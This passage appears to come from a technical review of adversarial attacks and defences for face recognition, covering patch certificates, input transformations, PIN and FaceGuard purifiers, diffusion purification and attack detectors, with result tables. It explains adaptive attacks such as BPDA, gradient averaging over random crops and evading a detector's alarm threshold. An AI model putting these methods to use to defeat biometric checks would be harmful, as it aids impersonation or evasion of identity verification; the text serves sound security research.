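Certification for changes in appearance has been less successful. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used smoothing to certify three face models against edits that preserve a person's identity. The models resisted its attacks fairly well, but their certified accuracy was remarkably low. Low certified accuracy doesn't prove that stronger attacks can fool the models, although the paper takes it as proof. The true robustness could lie anywhere between the certified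 accuracy and the accuracy under the best attack so far.

### Certificates for patches

Wu and colleagues did not settle how to certify a network against rectangular patches. One method classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote among the results. A small patch overlaps only some of the strips, so it can change only those votes, whatever its colours.

Suppose the system takes 112 vertical strips from a 112-pixel-wide crop, and each strip casts one vote. Each strip is 12 pixels wide and starts one pixel after the last, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 16 pixels wide touches at most 16 + 12 − 1 = 27 strips. Each changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to a rival, so the patch cannot change the result if the leader is more than 54 votes ahead.

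For matching, the system could average the strips' embeddings. If each embedding has length 1, changing 27 of the 112 can move the average by at most 2 × 27/112, or about 0.48. The operator can guarantee the decision when the average is farther than this from the threshold.

In this scheme, a strip 12 pixels wide may contain too little of the face to identify anyone. A face mask or a pair of glasses can also stretch across nearly every vertical strip, which leaves no guarantee. Horizontal strips would handle glasses better, but a mask covers many of those too. Like DOA, a patch certificate depends on the patch size and shape its designer assumed.

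### Why the detector is outside the guarantee

A certificate for the recognition model applies to changes in the crop it receives. An attacker changes the photograph, which can also move the crop, as the perturbations did in Croft and colleagues' tests. If a half-pixel shift changed the crop's values by a typical 5 brightness levels, the ℓ2 change over the whole crop would be 3.8, more than six times the radius of 0.58 in the smoothing example. The certificate would then no longer apply, even if the attacker had barely altered the face.

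The operator could certify every crop position that the detector might plausibly choose, but would first need to prove how far an attacker can shift the crop. Even then, a dodger could hide the face from the detector.

Smoothing the complete system would avoid this gap, because it would add the noise before detection. But face detectors often fail on noisy pictures. When Kang and colleagues submitted faces with Gaussian noise to three commercial services, Tencent's found no face in 49% of cases, iFLYTEK's in 72% and Aliyun's in 90%. When Aliyun's service did find a face, its answer was right 99% of the time. For many pictures, a smoothed system built on such a detector would return "no face" as its most common answer, and could certify only that answer.

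## Tests of defences that clean or screen the input

Retraining a recognition model to resist attacks lowers its accuracy, and an operator who rents recognition from another company can't retrain the model at all. An operator can avoid both problems by leaving the model unchanged and adding a step in front of it. That step can transform every picture, which may disrupt a perturbation; it can estimate the perturbation and remove it (purification); or it can detect attacked pictures and reject them.

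A defence that cleans or screens the input can look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only on images attacked before it was added. An attacker who knows about the defence can account for it when computing the perturbation. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it is the relevant test for a defence in use.

### Shifting, blurring and re-cropping

Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, tested simple transformations on 4,820 pictures of 366 people from Flickr albums. Their recogniser was a closed-set classifier that received only the head, cropped with a hand-marked box. The crop therefore included hair and ears but very little else, and they used no face detector.

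The perturbation had an ℓ2 size of at most 1,000 on the 0–255 scale, which is about 2.6 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image. The table shows how often GoogLeNet still identified the person correctly. For the random transformations, the recogniser averaged its scores over five versions of each picture.

| What the recogniser does first | No attack | DeepFool | GAMAN |
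|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Resizes and rounds to whole levels | 87.8% | 51.8% | 4.0% |
| Also shifts by up to 10% | 87.6% | 75.6% | 6.6% |
| Also adds noise | 64.0% | 56.5% | 15.0% |
| Also blurs | 81.2% | 72.5% | 22.2% |
| Also crops by up to 10% and enlarges | 85.4% | 76.9% | 16.7% |
| Combines all four | 87.3% | 75.5% | 9.9% |

Random cropping appears to be an excellent defence against DeepFool but a poor one against GAMAN, the researchers' own method. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image at the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance pushes it back to the correct side. GAMAN continues for up to 100 steps and moves the image well inside the wrong label's region. Neither attack accounted for the transformations.

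Blurring also did well in a competition described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025). The winning entry for resisting attacks blurred each picture before passing it to FaceNet. Impersonation with SI-FGSM, a gradient attack, succeeded 6.1% of the time against this entry and 10.9% of the time against one that used a large denoising network. But the denoising entry also used a different recognition model, which was much less accurate on unattacked pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that blurring beats denoising. The denoising entry resisted dodging better under PI-FGSM, another gradient attack. Blurring did little against cruder damage, and a grid of black lines still prevented a match 71% of the time.

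### Computing an attack through a random transformation

Random cropping protects less than it seems to, because the attacker can average the gradient over many random crops, as the makers of adversarial glasses average over head positions. Suppose raising one pixel value helps the attacker by 1 unit on average, but the effect varies between crops with a standard deviation of 3. An attacker who uses one crop changes the pixel in the right direction about 63% of the time. Averaging over 25 crops reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 and raises that figure to about 95%.

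Some transformations have no useful gradient. Rounding to whole brightness levels, for example, gives the same output for small changes in the input and then jumps. The attacker can run the real transformation forwards and use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a step that changes the picture only slightly, the substitute can return its input unchanged.

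### A game between photo owner and recogniser

Oh and colleagues modelled a game in which the photo owner chooses how to prepare the perturbation and the recogniser chooses how to process the picture. Each player knows the other's options but not which one the other has chosen. The owner can use plain GAMAN or one of five versions that average the gradient over the transformations named in their rows of the payoff table. Each number in the table is the percentage of people GoogLeNet recognises, so the owner wants a low number and the recogniser a high one.

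| Owner prepares for | Resize and round | Shift | Noise | Blur | Crop | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Shift | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Noise | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| Blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Crop | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| All four | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

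Preparing for random cropping cuts the benefit of random cropping from 16.7% to 3.4%, and preparing for blur cuts it further, to 3.1%. Blur is the best choice for an owner who always prepares for the same defence, because the highest number in its row is 8.6, lower than the highest in any other row.

The owner can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In the best mix, the owner prepares for blur 61% of the time and for all four transformations 39% of the time. If the recogniser adds noise, it then recognises 0.61 × 8.6 + 0.39 × 5.2, or about 7.3% of people. If it blurs, it recognises 0.61 × 5.8 + 0.39 × 9.5, or about 7.2%, and every other column gives less. The owner can therefore hold recognition to about 7.3% whatever the recogniser chooses. With its own best mix, noise 52% of the time and blur 48%, the recogniser can guarantee itself about the same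 rate. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees must be equal in games of this kind. For the other three networks, the bounds ranged from 4.9% to 8.5%.

The guarantee covers only the choices in the table. If the owner hadn't known that the recogniser might add noise, preparing for blur would have seemed to limit the recogniser to 5.8%, but it could have reached 8.6% by adding noise. The game also assumes that the owner has a copy of the recogniser's network and that the network never changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later defeated cloaks by retraining the network.

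The 7.3% is also an average for single pictures. If somebody posted 20 pictures of themselves and the outcomes were independent, the recogniser would have about a 78% chance of naming them correctly in at least one.

The payoff table leaves out the defence's effect on unaltered pictures, where the recogniser's best mix would recognise only about 72% of people instead of 87.8%. If few people cloak their photographs, adding noise to every picture would lose far more matches than it recovered.

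### Projecting the perturbation away

Purification is meant to recover the original face. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called PIN in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* and tested it against attacks designed to account for it. PIN uses principal components, which are face-like patterns computed from a collection of photographs. Adding the right amount of each pattern to the average face approximately reproduces any face in the collection.

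PIN works in four steps:

1. Before use, the program computes components from 5,000 ordinary face crops and keeps the 2,500 that account for the most variation.
2. For each new crop, converted to greyscale, a network gives every component a probability, and the program draws a random selection from them.
3. The program rebuilds the face from the selected components alone.
4. The recognition model receives the rebuilt face.

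If m is the average face and the columns of B are the selected components, the third step computes

x_clean = B Bᵀ(x − m) + m.

The researchers trained the selection network by adding random noise to faces and rewarding it for rebuilding the clean face from few components. They used no adversarial images in training, so the method couldn't overfit to one kind of attack.

A greyscale crop has 12,544 pixel values, and random noise spreads evenly over that many independent directions. If the network selects 1,000 components, projecting onto them removes about 92% of the noise's energy. Projection also leaves an attacker fewer directions to work with, but it doesn't weaken a perturbation δ built entirely from the selected components, because then B Bᵀδ = δ.

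The researchers attacked one picture in each pair from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The perturbation's overall size was 4% of the picture's, or about 5 brightness levels per pixel value for a picture of medium brightness. The table gives ArcFace's equal error rate, which would be 50% for random guessing. A rate above 50% means that, after the attack, ArcFace tended to score pairs showing the same person as less alike than pairs showing strangers.

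| Defence | No attack | PGD, ignoring the defence | PGD, through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| First 200 components | 9.1% | 22.9% | 93.2% |
| First 2,000 components | 0.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| MagNet, an autoencoder | 1.5% | 46.1% | 98.7% |
| HGD, a denoising network | 1.1% | 49.7% | 89.6% |
| PIN | 2.0% | 29.8% | 63.3% |

In a test that ignored the defence, the first 200 components would have ranked above PIN. The adaptive attack reversed that order and made almost every other defence nearly useless. PIN did best, but it was still worse than guessing, and its error rose to 88.4% when the researchers ran PGD for 100 steps. PIN was more useful against the single-step FGSM. Its error under the adaptive version was 14.5%, compared with 42.0% for the undefended model.

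Ren and colleagues also checked whether PIN works only by making the attacker's gradient less useful. When a defence works that way, a single-step attack can beat an iterative one, and a transferred attack can beat one computed through the defence. They saw neither sign. They also tried BPDA, replacing the random selection with a cut-off at a probability of 0.5, and the error under PGD rose only from 63.3% to 68.2%. But a cut-off has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so this attack probably treats the selection as fixed and can't be optimised to change it.

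PIN resisted a digital forehead sticker much better. The researchers computed one sticker to make 1,000 people match a single target. It succeeded 74.4% of the time on the undefended model, 2.4% with PIN, and 7.2% when they recomputed the sticker through PIN. MagNet's error went from 4.1% to 34.9% in the same test. A sticker made for one wearer might do better, because it is hard to make one that works for everybody.

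PIN runs before the recognition model, so it also works with services whose models outsiders can't inspect. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, Amazon's service accepted 2.9% of genuine pairs from a public set of attacked faces, and 69.0% after PIN cleaned the pictures. The attacks in that set were not designed to get past PIN.

### Repairing only suspicious faces

Cleaning every picture also damages unattacked ones. PIN raised the error rate on unattacked faces from 0.44% to 1.95%. Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, therefore distinguish methods that clean every picture from those that clean only pictures a detector has flagged. The second kind should cause fewer false rejections.

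In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained three networks together on aligned crops. A generator produced varied perturbations that stopped FaceNet from matching a face, and a detector learned to distinguish the perturbed faces from real ones. A purifier learned to estimate each perturbation so that the program could subtract it. In use, a picture goes to the purifier only if the detector flags it.

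FaceGuard was tested on ArcFace with six kinds of attack that were not used in its training. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the undefended model accepted 34.3% of attacked genuine pairs, and FaceGuard raised this to 77.5%. Acceptance of unattacked genuine pairs went from 99.82% to 99.81%. The best of the five other purifiers tested raised acceptance under attack to 61.4%, but lowered acceptance of unattacked pairs to 97.5%.

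Deb and colleagues report no attack computed through FaceGuard. An attacker with a copy could minimise

s( f(x′), f(r) ) + β · D(x′),

where s is the similarity to the stored photograph, D is the detector's score and β balances the two. If D stays below the alarm threshold, the purifier never runs, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat it.

In one training experiment, the generator was trained to fool the detector itself, and the detector's accuracy on a separate attack ended at 50%, no better than guessing. This hints that an adaptive attack might defeat the detector, but it isn't a proper adaptive test, because the detector was still learning and a finished one might be harder to fool.

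Other purifiers redraw part of the image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes Jujutsu, which finds the region that most influences the model's output and repaints it using the surrounding pixels. This could remove a sticker from a cheek, but if the person wore patterned glasses, Jujutsu would have to generate new eyes, which might not resemble the wearer's.

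### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, uses one to redraw a picture. It first mixes the attacked picture with noise,

x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n,

and then runs the model to remove the noise, along with as much of the perturbation as possible. With α = 0.9, pixel values from −1 to 1 and noise n of standard deviation 1, the added noise has a typical strength of 40 brightness levels, so it largely hides a perturbation of 8 levels at any one pixel.

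The noise also hides real detail. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that adding it equally everywhere damages normal pixels enough to cause wrong predictions, so they vary its strength across the picture. Their work concerns general images. Faces may be harder to clean this way, because redrawing an eye may change whose face it appears to be, even if the picture is still recognisable as a face.

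*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) states that existing purifiers are slow and work poorly against unrestricted attacks, which aren't limited to small pixel changes. *TAIGen* (2025) describes an adaptive attack that breaks diffusion purifiers with a loss designed to cause errors in the reconstruction.

Someone collecting photographs could use the same method to remove cloaks. *Fragile by Design* (2025) considers ordinary filters and DiffPure for removing protective perturbations, though those perturbations are meant to stop an image generator from imitating someone. Developers of cloaks have started to respond, and *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) treats purification as something a cloak must withstand.

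### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

A detector that rejects attacked pictures suits a border gate, because a rejected impostor stays outside. It suits surveillance less well, because someone trying to avoid recognition succeeds if the system discards their picture without alerting anyone.

Deb and colleagues showed that detectors can do badly on attacks missing from their training. They trained a simple binary classifier on three gradient attacks and tested it on equal numbers of real and attacked faces, so guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 92–95% on the attacks it was trained on, but 69% on an attack that changed only parts of the face, 50% on one that warped the face and 50% on one that edited its appearance.

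FaceGuard's detector, which was trained on the varied perturbations its generator produced, did far better. It wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real faces, or 0.3%, and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones. Of the 46 it missed, 44 were warped faces.

The 2025 competition's results were less favourable to detectors. Entrants trained their detectors on ten kinds of attack, and the organisers tested them on four, using good-quality pictures similar to visa photographs. The organisers call all four unseen, but PI-FGSM was also among the ten, so only three were new.

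| Entry | Genuine pictures flagged | Attacked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first version | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| BioLab, second version | 17.0% | 0.2% |
| Team-Roma | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Polish Samurai | 15.2% | 0.5% |

A fifth entry flagged nothing. Even the winner, BioLab's first version, would stop about one honest traveller in 29. Team-Roma's detector raised few false alarms but was worse at detecting the grid of black lines. Given a clean picture and one attacked with the grid, it would score the attacked one higher 77% of the time, compared with about 99% for all four attacks together.

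Part of the trade-off comes from where each team set its alarm threshold, which an operator could adjust. But if only one picture in 10,000 is attacked, even a detector with FaceGuard's error rates would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Tremoço and colleagues generated the attacks without using any of the submitted detectors, and computed the gradient-based attacks on a separate ArcFace model. The competition therefore measures how well the detectors detect unfamiliar attacks, but not whether an attacker with a copy of a detector could evade it.

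### Does alignment make cleaning easier?

Aligned faces vary so little that they seem easy to purify, and the component tests partly support this. Rebuilding faces from 2,000 components, fewer than a sixth of the number of pixel values, raised ArcFace's error on ordinary pairs only from 0.44% to 0.53%. The remaining components contain almost nothing needed for recognition, so a defender can discard any perturbation in them with little loss of accuracy.

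The advantage also depends on the faces being regular in other ways. When Ren and colleagues used components from Labeled Faces in the Wild to clean a collection that includes profile views, the error on unattacked pairs rose from 3.3% to 20.3%. On MegaFace, components from a different collection gave an error of 10.4%, compared with 3.8% for components from MegaFace's own pictures. FaceGuard's false alarms also tended to involve faces in extreme poses.

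Regularity helps much less against an adaptive attack. Cleaning with the first 2,000 components left an error of 99.0% under PGD, almost the same as with no defence. The cleaning has to keep the directions that distinguish one person from another, and an attacker can use them.

When Oh and colleagues shifted unattacked pictures by up to 10%, their head classifier lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Random shifting and cropping might lower accuracy more for a model trained on precisely aligned crops.

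JPEG works because general photographs are also compressible, so the component results don't prove that faces are easier to clean. A direct test would apply the same purification method to aligned faces, the same faces with random shifts and rotations, and photographs of objects. The researchers would have to retrain the purifier for each set and use adaptive attacks that target the model through it. Without those attacks, cleaning could look easy on all three sets.
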